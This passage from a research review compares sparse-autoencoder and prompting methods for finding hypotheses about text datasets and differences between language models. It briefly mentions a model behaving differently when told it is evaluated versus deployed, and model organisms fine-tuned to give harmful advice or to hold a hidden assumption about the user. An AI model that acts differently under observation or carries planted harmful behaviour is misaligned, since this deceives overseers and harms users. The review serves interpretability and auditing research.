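On Bills, BERTopic beat HypotheSAEs on surface similarity and nearly matched its F1 score. Clustering is designed to find topics, so BERTopic should do well on these tasks. Most of the SAE's errors were in the scope of a topic. On the five-topic Wikipedia task, it found hurricanes and *The Simpsons* exactly, but it proposed New York State routes when the true topic was roads in the north-eastern United States. HypoGeniC and NLParam missed several topics entirely.

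The scores also depend on how specific the labels are. Movva and colleagues adjusted which texts they gave GPT-4o when labelling Wikipedia latents, so that the labels would be about as narrow as the topics. Otherwise a latent for European leaders could get a label about Napoleon. They made a comparable adjustment to BERTopic by tuning its minimum cluster size.

### How fair the comparison was

HypotheSAEs, BERTopic and NLParam all started from the same OpenAI embeddings, so the SAE did not benefit from a better representation of the text. GPT-4o-mini judged every method's hypotheses on the held-out data. But HypoGeniC, the direct-prompting method, uses one model to propose and score hypotheses, and Movva and colleagues ran it with its default, GPT-4o-mini. Its hypotheses therefore came from a weaker model than GPT-4o, which wrote the SAE's labels. A stronger model might have narrowed the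 gap between the two methods.

The methods also had different amounts of training data. HypoGeniC and NLParam use a language model to annotate every training text, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts, which is a tenth of the Yelp reviews and less than a fifth of the speech excerpts. That is still far more than the 200 examples HypoGeniC's developers used or the 4,748 NLParam's developers used. The limit also cannot explain the result on Headlines, where the training set has only 8,800 pairs and every method could use all of them.

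The reason for the limit was cost. These are the figures for generating hypotheses on Congress, at OpenAI's prices in January 2025:

| Method | Time in minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18.1 | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs with one label per latent | 7.9 | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 3.0 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 575.4 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 904.9 | $69.92 |

An SAE computes all its latents for a text in one quick pass, and the language model only has to label the 20 that Lasso selects. A simpler version of the method generates one label per latent and skips the fidelity check. On Congress, 14 of its 20 hypotheses were significant, compared with 15 for the full method. BERTopic, which also had a single label for each cluster, produced 10 significant hypotheses, so the fidelity check can't explain much of the SAE method's lead.

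HypotheSAEs differs from the baselines in its selection and labelling steps as well as in the SAE. To isolate the SAE's effect, Movva and colleagues replaced only that part of the method. With the SAE, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 30 when it was replaced by 20 of the original embedding dimensions, 27 with a supervised bottleneck, and 23 with principal component analysis (a standard way to compress data). The labels' mean F1 score was 0.84 with the SAE and at most 0.64 without it, which supports the explanation that latents are easier to describe than other features.

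When raw embedding dimensions replace the SAE, HypotheSAEs' lead over NLParam shrinks from 21 hypotheses to 6. This is the strongest evidence that the SAE itself matters. The same test shows that the rest of the method is good, because embedding dimensions still did better than all three published baselines, even though they have no readable meaning of their own.

### Human preference data

Developers train language models partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. These choices serve as labels, so researchers can use an SAE to look for what people favour. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the difference. Their SAEs have only 32 latents, and an average of four are active per pair. A latent can be positive or negative, depending on which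 response has more of the property it represents.

They compared the method with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which Findeis and colleagues published in 2025. ICAI asks a language model to propose principles behind the choices in individual pairs, then clusters and ranks the principles. Each method supplied its top ten features for each of five datasets. The separate columns below count the features that are significant when each method has its own regression, controlling for response length. The joint columns count those that are significant when both methods' features are in one regression.

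| Dataset | SAE, separate | ICAI, separate | SAE, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

The SAE leads overall, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the methods tie when hypotheses are tested separately, and ICAI is ahead in the joint regression. ICAI tended to find broad principles, such as answering directly with specifics, while the SAE found narrower ones. ICAI missed that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses, tend to vote against refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues estimate that refusing lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

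The 43 survivors may not be comparable with the 45 from HypotheSAEs. For ICAI, a language model judged which response fitted each principle better. Movva, Milli and colleagues describe no such step for the SAE features in this comparison, so they seem to have used the latents' own values. If so, the regression tested the latents rather than their labels, and it compared precise numbers with a judge's coarser verdicts. Labels did have to pass an earlier check that required a judge's verdicts to correlate significantly with the latent over 300 pairs, but a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough. On average, only 19.6 of the 32 latents per dataset passed, but that was more than the 12.7 for raw embedding dimensions.

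An experiment supports the finding about refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues reversed the human choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal latent was strongest. They then trained a reward model, which scores responses according to human preferences, on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark was 46.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent without the reversals, and its other scores did not fall significantly. The examples identified using the latent had evidently been making the reward model less safe.

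Another significant hypothesis is easy to misread. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Many of these responses brought it up where it was irrelevant, for example when a user asked for help building a website, so the annotators did not necessarily dislike the subject.

Other researchers have built reward models from SAE latents. *SparseRM* (2025) uses latents from a Gemma model, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label latents that correlate with human preferences. Both illustrate their latents with selected examples, such as one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". These examples show that some labels make sense, but not how often hypotheses survive confirmation.

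### Retests by other groups

Independent comparisons are less favourable to SAEs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) used the congressional bills to build pairs of text collections that differed in known subtopics. Each method had to find three differences within social policy while other differences were present. When social policy was as common as the other topics, HypotheSAEs had an F1 score of 0.39. Direct prompting scored 0.33, or 0.41 when it also used information about the topics. HypotheSAEs had a clear lead on surface similarity, as graded by GPT-4.1, scoring 0.56 against 0.33 for the better prompting method.

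When social policy was rare in one of the collections, the F1 score fell to 0.09 or below for prompting and to 0.23 for the SAE. But the random baseline also scored 0.23, so the SAE's lead over prompting does not mean it found the right differences. Xu and colleagues improved on this result by changing how the method selects latents to control for each text's topic.

Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger retest in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. They ran HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC with the same newer model, Qwen3-32B, which removes HypoGeniC's disadvantage in the original comparison. They then measured how accurately GPT-4o predicted labels using each method's hypotheses. The last column gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it reasoned about each text without hypotheses or examples.

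| Task | Training examples | HypotheSAEs | HypoGeniC | No hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Under 1,000 | 62.9% | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| News headlines | Under 1,000 | 61.9% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Signs of stress | Under 1,000 | 60.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| AI-generated text | Under 1,000 | 76.9% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Persuasive arguments | Under 1,000 | 87.1% | 93.0% | 83.2% |
| Changing views on Reddit | 4,000 | 59.2% | 61.0% | 65.0% |
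| Persuasive tweets | 5,000 | 54.1% | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| Congressional speeches | 40,000 | 73.9% | 72.6% | 73.7% |

HypotheSAEs was ahead of HypoGeniC only on congressional speeches, by 1.3 points. This was by far the largest dataset, and the smaller size of the others may partly explain why HypotheSAEs was not ahead on them. An SAE has to learn its latents from the texts under study, whereas a language model has already learned many concepts and needs only a few examples to propose some of them. Even in the original experiments, Movva and colleagues found that the SAE for Headlines lost a good deal of the predictive information in the embeddings, and they suspected that about 14,000 headlines were too few to train a larger SAE.

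These accuracies measure prediction rather than how many hypotheses survive, so they don't contradict the original survival counts. HypoGeniC had already predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheseSAEs while producing fewer significant hypotheses. But the accuracies show that the SAE's broader list often has no predictive advantage, and on six of the eight tasks GPT-4o was more accurate with no hypotheses.

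Sengupta and colleagues ran the retest to evaluate their own method, ExperiGen. In ExperiGen, one language-model agent proposes hypotheses, another tests them with statistical software, and the first uses the results to revise its ideas. The researchers report that ExperiGen finds two to four times as many significant hypotheses as the earlier methods, and its accuracy on congressional speeches was 79.4 per cent. ExperiGen does not use an SAE, so a more elaborate prompting method can outperform HypotheSAEs even on the dataset that suits HypotheSAEs best.

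Data scientists also reviewed hypotheses that had already passed, and rejected 20 to 25 per cent of those from earlier methods and under 5 per cent of those from ExperiGen. One rejected hypothesis was that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker. It has the highest separation score of the SAE's Republican hypotheses on Congress. The phrase belongs to routine business that the majority party manages, and Republicans held the majority when most of the speeches were given. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association was reversed.

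## The case for sparse autoencoders on model outputs

An analyst comparing responses from language models wants a short list of how they differ. The only label on each response is the model that produced it, so there is no star rating or party label to predict. Jiang and colleagues provide the main evidence that SAEs do this better than prompting. When they compared one model with nine others, hypotheses from their SAE passed the one-point test more often than those from two prompting baselines, but the methods did about equally well in comparisons of only two sets of responses.

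### The comparisons and the baselines

The SAE reads hidden states from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. An earlier post by the same team, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that an average of 121 of the SAE's 65,536 latents are active per token. Goodfire's software accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the team analysed only shorter texts. The results therefore cover ordinary chatbot responses, not long agent transcripts.

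The researchers made six comparisons. In three, they looked for what was unique to Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro among ten leading models, using 1,000 prompts from the LMArena website. In the fourth, they compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the language model that developers had fine-tuned to handle images as part of LLaVA-Next. The last two used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2,000 programming problems. The researchers told the model either that it was being evaluated or that it was deployed in production, and compared its responses with those it gave without either message.

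In both prompting baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads all the responses to a prompt and lists properties that only the target's response has. One baseline then summarises these properties in batches of 100 prompts and condenses the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. The other embeds the properties, sorts them into exactly ten clusters, and names each cluster from the five properties nearest its centre. Both baselines use only the discovery stage of VibeCheck.

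Like the baselines, the SAE method ends with a language model that words the hypotheses, but this model gets more information. It receives the measured frequency difference for each latent, along with a text that activates the latent and one that does not. It is told to ignore latents with unreliable descriptions and is allowed to return fewer than ten hypotheses.

### How many hypotheses passed

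Jiang and colleagues chart the verification rates, and their appendix lists the hypotheses that passed. The counts below come from the appendix. The figures in brackets are the average differences, in percentage points, among the hypotheses that passed.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 4 (32.9) | 3 (10.7) | 5 (14.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 4 (22.4) | 5 (7.1) | 5 (16.6) |
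| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 2 (26.1) | 1 (7.6) | 1 (13.1) |
| Three two-way comparisons together | 15 | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 32 | 34 |

The lists leave out failed hypotheses, so they give an exact rate only for clustering, which always produces ten hypotheses. Clustering produced 11 valid hypotheses out of 30 in the comparisons with nine other models, and 23 out of 30 in the two-way comparisons.

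The SAE did not find more valid hypotheses than clustering. Its higher rate in the first two rows must come from proposing fewer hypotheses, since four survivors give a rate above five in ten only if it proposed at most seven. This measure favors a method that can stop early over one that must name ten clusters, coherent or not.

The SAE leads more clearly in the size of the differences. In the comparisons with nine other models, 8 of its 10 valid hypotheses show a difference of more than ten points, compared with 6 of 11 for clustering and 2 of 9 for summarising. A ten-point threshold would therefore have favoured the SAE more than the one-point threshold did. The one-point threshold also counts some differences that are due to chance.

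Some of these large differences are less informative than they look. The two largest for Grok-4, offering further help (46.3 points) and asking for more context (45.6 points), can overlap, since a response that ends by inviting the user to clarify would count towards both. Another difference, malformed characters in GPT-OSS-120B's responses (35.4 points), might come from a fault in how the responses were stored rather than from the model.

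The methods also tend to find different kinds of properties. For LLaVA-Next, the leading SAE hypotheses concerned stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" (8.6 points) and sarcastic language (5 points), while the summarising baseline found flawed reasoning (5.3 points) and factual errors (2.3 points). A developer would probably want to hear about the flawed reasoning first, even though the stray words differ more in frequency. Jiang and colleagues describe the SAE's hypotheses as more granular and the baselines' as higher-level. For example, one valid SAE hypothesis was that Gemini 2.5 Flash used the word "the" to introduce a problem more often when told that it was being evaluated.

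The researchers also measured *coverage*, the share of the target's responses that fit at least one hypothesis that none of the competing responses fit. This tests the list as a whole, because ten hypotheses about the same habit would cover few responses. The SAE had higher coverage in the comparisons with nine other models, and similar or slightly lower coverage in the two-way comparisons. The researchers conclude that prompting remains useful for simple comparisons, or when cost is not a concern.

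### Why the SAE might do better with many models

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the baselines lose information when they compress thousands of remarks into a few phrases. It is hard to describe a difference briefly and still capture what is distinctive about the target. An SAE largely avoids this problem because it counts properties from a fixed dictionary.

The lists of hypotheses give this explanation some support. All three methods noticed some of the same habits, but the measured differences depended heavily on the wording:

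| Habit | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 invites further input | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B uses tables | 38.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with enthusiasm | 50.9 | Not among its valid hypotheses | 13.1 |

The summarising baseline grouped tables with numbered sections and clear headings, which other models also use often, while the SAE hypothesis described only table syntax. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the SAE hypothesis described openings such as "Of course!", while the clustering baseline's description was much vaguer: engaging and often reassuring opening remarks. But clustering nearly matched the SAE on the other two habits, so compression does not always obscure a difference. The SAE method also compresses, reducing as many as 200 latents to ten hypotheses.

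The size of the differences between the datasets may matter as much as the number of models. Although the comparison of LLaVA-Next and Vicuna involved just two models, only 4 of its 10 clustering hypotheses passed, no better than the 5 of 10 for Grok-4. The high total for two-way comparisons comes from the programming comparisons, where 19 of 20 hypotheses passed. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated or deployed made its responses more detailed in many ways at once, so almost any hypothesis about thorough explanation would be correct.

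Another, simpler explanation for the SAE's advantage is that it ranks candidates by the quantity the test measures. For each latent, it subtracts the highest frequency among the other models from the target's frequency, and the test later applies the same subtraction to the judge's verdicts. The baselines identify what is unique to the target's response one prompt at a time, without ever calculating a frequency across the whole dataset.

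Suppose Grok-4 and one competitor each use an analogy in 40 per cent of their responses, independently, and the other eight models never do. Grok-4 would then be the only model to use one on $0.4 \times 0.6 = 24$ per cent of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, this could produce 240 remarks that Grok-4 uniquely uses analogies, enough for a large cluster. The hypothesis would fail because the two models use analogies equally often. The SAE method would discard the latent at the start if the latent tracks analogies accurately.

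With only two models, there would also be about 240 remarks in the other direction, and a summary could take them into account. With nine competitors, the baseline's instructions allow such a remark only if the target lacks a property that all nine have, so most of these remarks would disappear. Prompting would therefore be less reliable in the larger comparisons, even if it worded every remark perfectly.

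Researchers could separate these explanations by having a judge estimate the frequency of each prompting candidate before choosing the final ten. Jiang and colleagues did not run that experiment, although Kempf and colleagues later compared an SAE with a stronger prompting pipeline. The original result shows that the whole SAE method beat two baselines on verification rate, but it does not isolate the SAE's contribution. Movva and colleagues did isolate it on labelled data by replacing only the SAE.

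### Cost

The SAE method used between about 2 and 8 times fewer tokens to generate hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets, each with nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Evaluation and deployment messages | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

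The saving is largest in comparisons of many models because the SAE's output can be reused. Llama processes each of the 10,000 responses from the ten models once, and the analyst can then compare any model with the rest by counting latents. The baselines have to process all 10,000 responses again for each of the three targets.

These figures count the tokens used to relabel latents but exclude training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done. They also add tokens read by Llama 3.3 70B to tokens processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the ratio of tokens may differ from the ratio of prices. The ratio also depends on the baseline's design. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reported 3.3 million tokens for prompting on LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, almost five times as many as for the SAE. The later summarising baseline needed about half as many tokens as prompting had, while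 the SAE's figure stayed the same.

### Differences known in advance

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the SAE could recover known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and chatbot responses in 13 tones with ordinary ones. GPT-5 then scored how closely the five latents with the largest differences matched the name of the genre or tone, on the same 0 to 1 scale that Movva and colleagues used. The simple baseline was to give GPT-5 both sets of texts and ask for one sentence describing the main difference.

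| Method | Film genres | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, top five latents | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, one sentence | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Prompting did better on films, and the two methods were nearly equal on tones. The scoring instructions had GPT-5 use the closest match when a text listed several items, so the SAE seems to have had five chances to match and prompting only one. But the prompting baseline used GPT-5, a stronger model than the one used for prompting in the main comparisons. The differences between the texts were also large and simple, and a prompted model has less to reconcile when one property separates all the texts.

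Some low scores are due to imprecise labels in the answer key. For the "organized" tone, the top latent, which was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, scored only 0.5. But the instruction used to produce that tone told the model to write its response as a list of frequently asked questions, so the latent described the change in the text more precisely than the word "organized" did.

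Other errors came from the labels. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* lists the third latent for the same tone as "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms", although the latent probably responded to the letter Q before each question. The top latent for a humorous tone was labelled as young adults' recreational and social activities. The main comparisons reduce such errors by relabelling the latents using the texts being studied.

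The result also depends on the SAE. Scores were notably lower when the researchers repeated the test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller reader model. An SAE with about 65,000 latents did better than one with about 16,000.

### Comparisons with text embeddings and topic models

The same SAE can also find correlations, cluster texts and search for texts with a given property. Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with embeddings for clustering and search, and with prompting and a word-based topic model for correlations. These results show whether latents capture properties that the alternatives miss, but they don't measure how often hypotheses about model differences survive confirmation.

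For correlations, the method looks for two latents that occur together unusually often even though their labels are unrelated. It measures this by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of texts in which latent $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which both latents are. The NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that 10 texts out of 1,000 are in Croatian and contain emojis, and neither property occurs elsewhere. All three shares are 0.01, so the NPMI is 1. If 40 texts in other languages also contain emojis, the share with emojis, $P(j)$, rises to 0.05 and the NPMI falls to $\log 20 / \log 100 \approx 0.65$.

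The researchers planted correlations like this one in a general collection of texts. The SAE's candidate pairs included the planted correlations, while prompting found them unreliably. In one test, the researchers planted each correlation in 1 per cent of 10,000 texts and prompted a model on ten batches. The model found the use of slang in discussions of baseball in all ten batches, but emojis in Croatian texts in only one. The SAE was judged by an easier criterion, because the researchers used keywords to pick out the relevant pairs from many candidates. An analyst who did not know what to look for would have to notice those pairs without keywords. The smaller Gemma SAE failed completely, and it often lacked a latent for the planted property, such as a latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

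A judge checked how strongly the properties in each proposed pair were correlated in real internet comments and general web text. The SAE's pairs generally had higher verified correlations than those from prompting or the topic model, which groups words that occur together. This comes closer to testing hypotheses than the planted examples do, but the researchers compared whole distributions of scores and set no threshold for a pair to pass.

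Latents let an analyst choose which aspect of the texts to cluster by, such as tone, by keeping only the latents relevant to it. Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. The SAE could group them by each aspect, while dense embeddings mostly grouped them by topic, even when the embedding model was instructed to do otherwise.

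The SAE's groups were not always easier to recognise. In the earlier mathematics example, a language model tried to assign each solution to its cluster using only the cluster descriptions. It correctly assigned 42, 94 and 98 per cent of the solutions in the three dense-embedding clusters, and 75, 55 and 73 per cent in the three SAE clusters. Lower agreement for the SAE is not surprising, because styles of reasoning overlap more than subjects such as money and time.

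Neither the clusters from the SAE nor those from general-purpose embeddings matched the human labels on two collections of tweets, labelled by sentiment and by emotion, although models fine-tuned for these tasks did well. An SAE may have many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise. Since every latent counts equally, the clustering may then separate one kind of sadness from another instead of sadness from surprise. The researchers tried changing which latents they kept, but this did not fix the problem.

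The search test used six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries each, such as "the model's response is repetitive". The strongest baseline had a language model write phrases that a matching text might contain, then searched for texts with similar embeddings. The scores are mean average precision, which is highest when all the relevant texts come first.

| Collection | Embeddings with generated phrases | SAE | Both combined |
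|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| General text | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE did better on responses, reasoning traces and stories, worse on prompts, and about the same on the other two collections. Combining the rankings gave the best score on five of the six, so the methods often find different texts. The researchers chose the settings for both methods by their average score on these same collections, which probably inflates all the figures somewhat.

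Scores on individual queries varied far more. For repetitive responses, the SAE scored 0.532 and the baseline 0.129. The baseline seemed to match the content of the generated phrases instead of their repetition. For example, its top result for a phrase that repeated "The sky is blue" was "Grass is green". The SAE's top results were repetitive. For responses that ask the user a question, the SAE scored only 0.159, against 0.499 for the baseline. Yet requests for more context were among the SAE's strongest hypotheses about Grok-4. An SAE can apparently detect well that a habit is more common in one model and still be poor at finding every example of it.

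### Hypotheses tested with new prompts

Jiang and colleagues followed up two hypotheses by collecting new responses. The first came from a search through 10,000 examples from Tulu-3's training data. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with latents about hope in the responses. When the researchers read the matching examples, they found mathematics answers containing "I hope it is correct". A language model prompted on the same data proposed 100 correlations, but not this one. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that generated the examples. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

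As described earlier, tests on new problems showed that having several parts and a character together triggered the phrase, to some extent even in coding questions. This is strong confirmation, because the researchers controlled the prompts and a related model never produced the phrase. But the SAE's original output was only a link between mathematics and hope. People worked out what the link meant, and further comparisons between parts of the data suggested which features to vary. So the experiment confirmed the result of the whole investigation, and a prompting method might have done well too with the same follow-up work.

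The second hypothesis came from a search for trends across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The researchers looked for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the response, whose correlation rose with each generation. They chose one of about 70 pairs, largely because it interested them. Its labels were role-play and poetic descriptions of natural phenomena. After relabelling, the second label became the personification of objects and settings.

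On 185 new role-play prompts, newer models did personify objects more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. This supports the trend across generations, but it is weaker evidence that role-play causes the habit, because the researchers report no matching set of creative prompts without a character to play. The prompt-generation instructions also asked for immersive storytelling, which itself encourages figurative language.

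Both hypotheses held up, but we can't estimate a survival rate from two selected successes. The researchers did not test a random sample of SAE hypotheses in new experiments or run comparable experiments on hypotheses from the baselines.

### Differences in what models predict well

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) use an SAE to find contexts in which one language model predicts existing text better than another. For each of about 80 million words, they join a 768-number embedding of the word in context to the probabilities that the two models assign to it. They then train an SAE with 3,000 latents on these 770-number vectors. They keep a latent only if the models' probabilities differ clearly on the words that activate it most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the latents and checks the labels, and the researchers correct or discard any labels that still do not fit.

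The resulting hypotheses are specific. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was better than the base model at predicting exclamation marks after emotional statements, but worse at predicting attributions to libraries and archives.

A model that predicts a word better than another model does in existing text may not write that word more often. To test this, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight hypotheses about specific strings, such as tabs and commas, and counted the strings in 500 new texts each from Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B. Six of the eight differences were significant in the predicted direction at the 0.05 level. One of the other two hypotheses concerned "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which did not occur in the sample. In 5,000 texts from each model, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

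Three of the six would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, and all six would pass the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The test uses new text and a different behaviour from the one that produced the hypotheses, so it is more demanding than the one-point test. But the researchers chose hypotheses about particular words because these were easy to count, and they did not compare the SAE with prompting or clustering.

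## The case that prompting a language model does as well

The prompting baselines in Jiang and colleagues' comparison were fairly basic. Neither checked its candidate hypotheses against the data before choosing its final ones, and one always had to name exactly ten clusters. Kempf and colleagues built a stronger prompting pipeline and compared it with an SAE method on three pairs of models. On new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate for two pairs, and the SAE method's were more accurate for the third. But the SAE method's hypotheses generally did worse on an earlier check against the data that produced them.

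These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because each comparison involved only two models, and Jiang and colleagues had also found little difference between the methods in two-way comparisons. The research groups also overlap. Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, and Lisa Dunlap, who led the work on VibeCheck, co-wrote the one that favours SAEs.

### Earlier prompting methods

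Researchers prompted language models to describe differences between datasets before they used SAEs to do so. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how the collections differed. Because GPT-3 could not take in many more texts at once, they repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. They then used a second model, the verifier, to check each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and kept the best five.

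They tested the method on 54 classification datasets that already had human-written descriptions. Without the verifier, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 came close to the human description on 4 datasets. The verifier raised this to 17, and fine-tuning GPT-3 for the task raised it to 33. A larger fine-tuned version reached 41, or 76 per cent.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, which took account of what the user wanted to know. It also reserved half of each dataset for validation. On synthetic problems with known answers, GPT-4 found the right difference 27 per cent of the time when a validator chose the best of its proposals, and 8 per cent when the researchers picked one at random. On real data, a system using GPT-3 produced 3,296 discoveries. Paid raters checked 21 of them on the reserved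 texts, and 13 (62 per cent) were significant. The researchers chose those 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so the survival rate for the full set is probably lower.

VibeCheck applied the approach to pairs of language models. After the discovery step, two LLM judges compare the responses on each proposed axis, such as "formal to friendly". Dunlap and colleagues drop an axis if the judges agree too little or if it barely separates the models. They then show GPT-4o the response pairs that the remaining axes misclassify and ask for new axes. In a comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predictions based on the axes matched responses to the right model 69 per cent of the time after one round and 80 per cent after three. Accuracy was 72 per cent with ten axes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the responses.

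VibeCheck's filter can also remove important findings. It drops hypotheses with a separability score below 0.05. This score is calculated the same way as the verified frequency difference, so the filter would exclude the harmful-advice hypothesis discussed earlier.

The proposals themselves were also incomplete. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on answers by people and by ChatGPT that 200 annotators had already compared. It found most of the differences the annotators had found, but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed this because it has the same weakness.

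### How Kempf and colleagues set up the comparison

Kempf and colleagues collected one response from each model to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts, limiting responses to 1,024 tokens, and used another 500 prompts for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two responses to each prompt. The pipeline then clustered these differences and turned each cluster into a hypothesis, as described earlier.

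Unlike Jiang and colleagues' clustering baseline, the pipeline does not fix the number of clusters. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of remarks and leaves isolated ones out. This reduces the need to base a hypothesis on remarks that have little in common.

The pipeline also requires one model to account for at least 65 per cent of a cluster's remarks, which helps remove behaviours that both models show equally often. In the earlier example, two models that use analogies equally often produce about 240 remarks in each direction. Because the pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, all 480 remarks can fall into one cluster, which the pipeline then discards because neither model reaches 65 per cent. This has roughly the same effect as subtracting one model's frequency from the other's, as the SAE method does.

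The rule is less reliable for small clusters. If each remark were equally likely to name either model, one model would still reach 65 per cent in about a quarter of clusters with 20 remarks, but in less than half a per cent of clusters with 100 remarks.

Kempf and colleagues kept Jiang and colleagues' reader model and SAE, but they gave the reader model the prompt for context and asked for 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to bring the total closer to the prompting pipeline's. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the SAE's hypotheses in the same format as the others, so that differences in phrasing would not affect the evaluation.

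### Results for the three pairs of models

Two of the pairs consisted of an ordinary model and a *model organism*, a version that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour. One model organism was the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which can make a model harmful on other subjects too. The other was the Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The third pair was the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025. Nobody had documented how these two differed.

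The table gives some of the hypotheses in shortened form, with their results on the 500 held-out prompts. The last column is a rating from 1 to 5 of how abstract each hypothesis is.

| Pair | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Prompting | Fine-tuned model gives unethical or dangerous advice | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives counter-intuitive or possibly harmful advice, often as an overconfident, simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
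| Qwen | Prompting | Fine-tuned model states false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Fine-tuned model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 3.33 |
| Gemma | Prompting | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter responses | 97.3% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemma | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives shorter answers, followed at once by the end-of-text marker | 96.3% | 32.7% | 3.67 |
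| Gemini | Prompting | Preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |
| Gemini | Prompting | Preview uses clear headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% | 2.67 |

Both the SAE and prompting methods found that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives harmful advice. The SAE hypothesis applied to about five times as many held-out pairs because it also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive or too simple. Its verified frequency difference is 0.16, compared with 0.034 for the prompting hypothesis. The broader wording makes the SAE hypothesis look stronger on this measure, but it describes the danger less directly.

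Some SAE hypotheses combine an important observation with a trivial one. For example, one hypothesis mentions both harmful acts and connecting words. The judge gives it a single verdict, so it could pass because of the harmful acts alone, even if the fine-tuned model used no more connecting words than the original.

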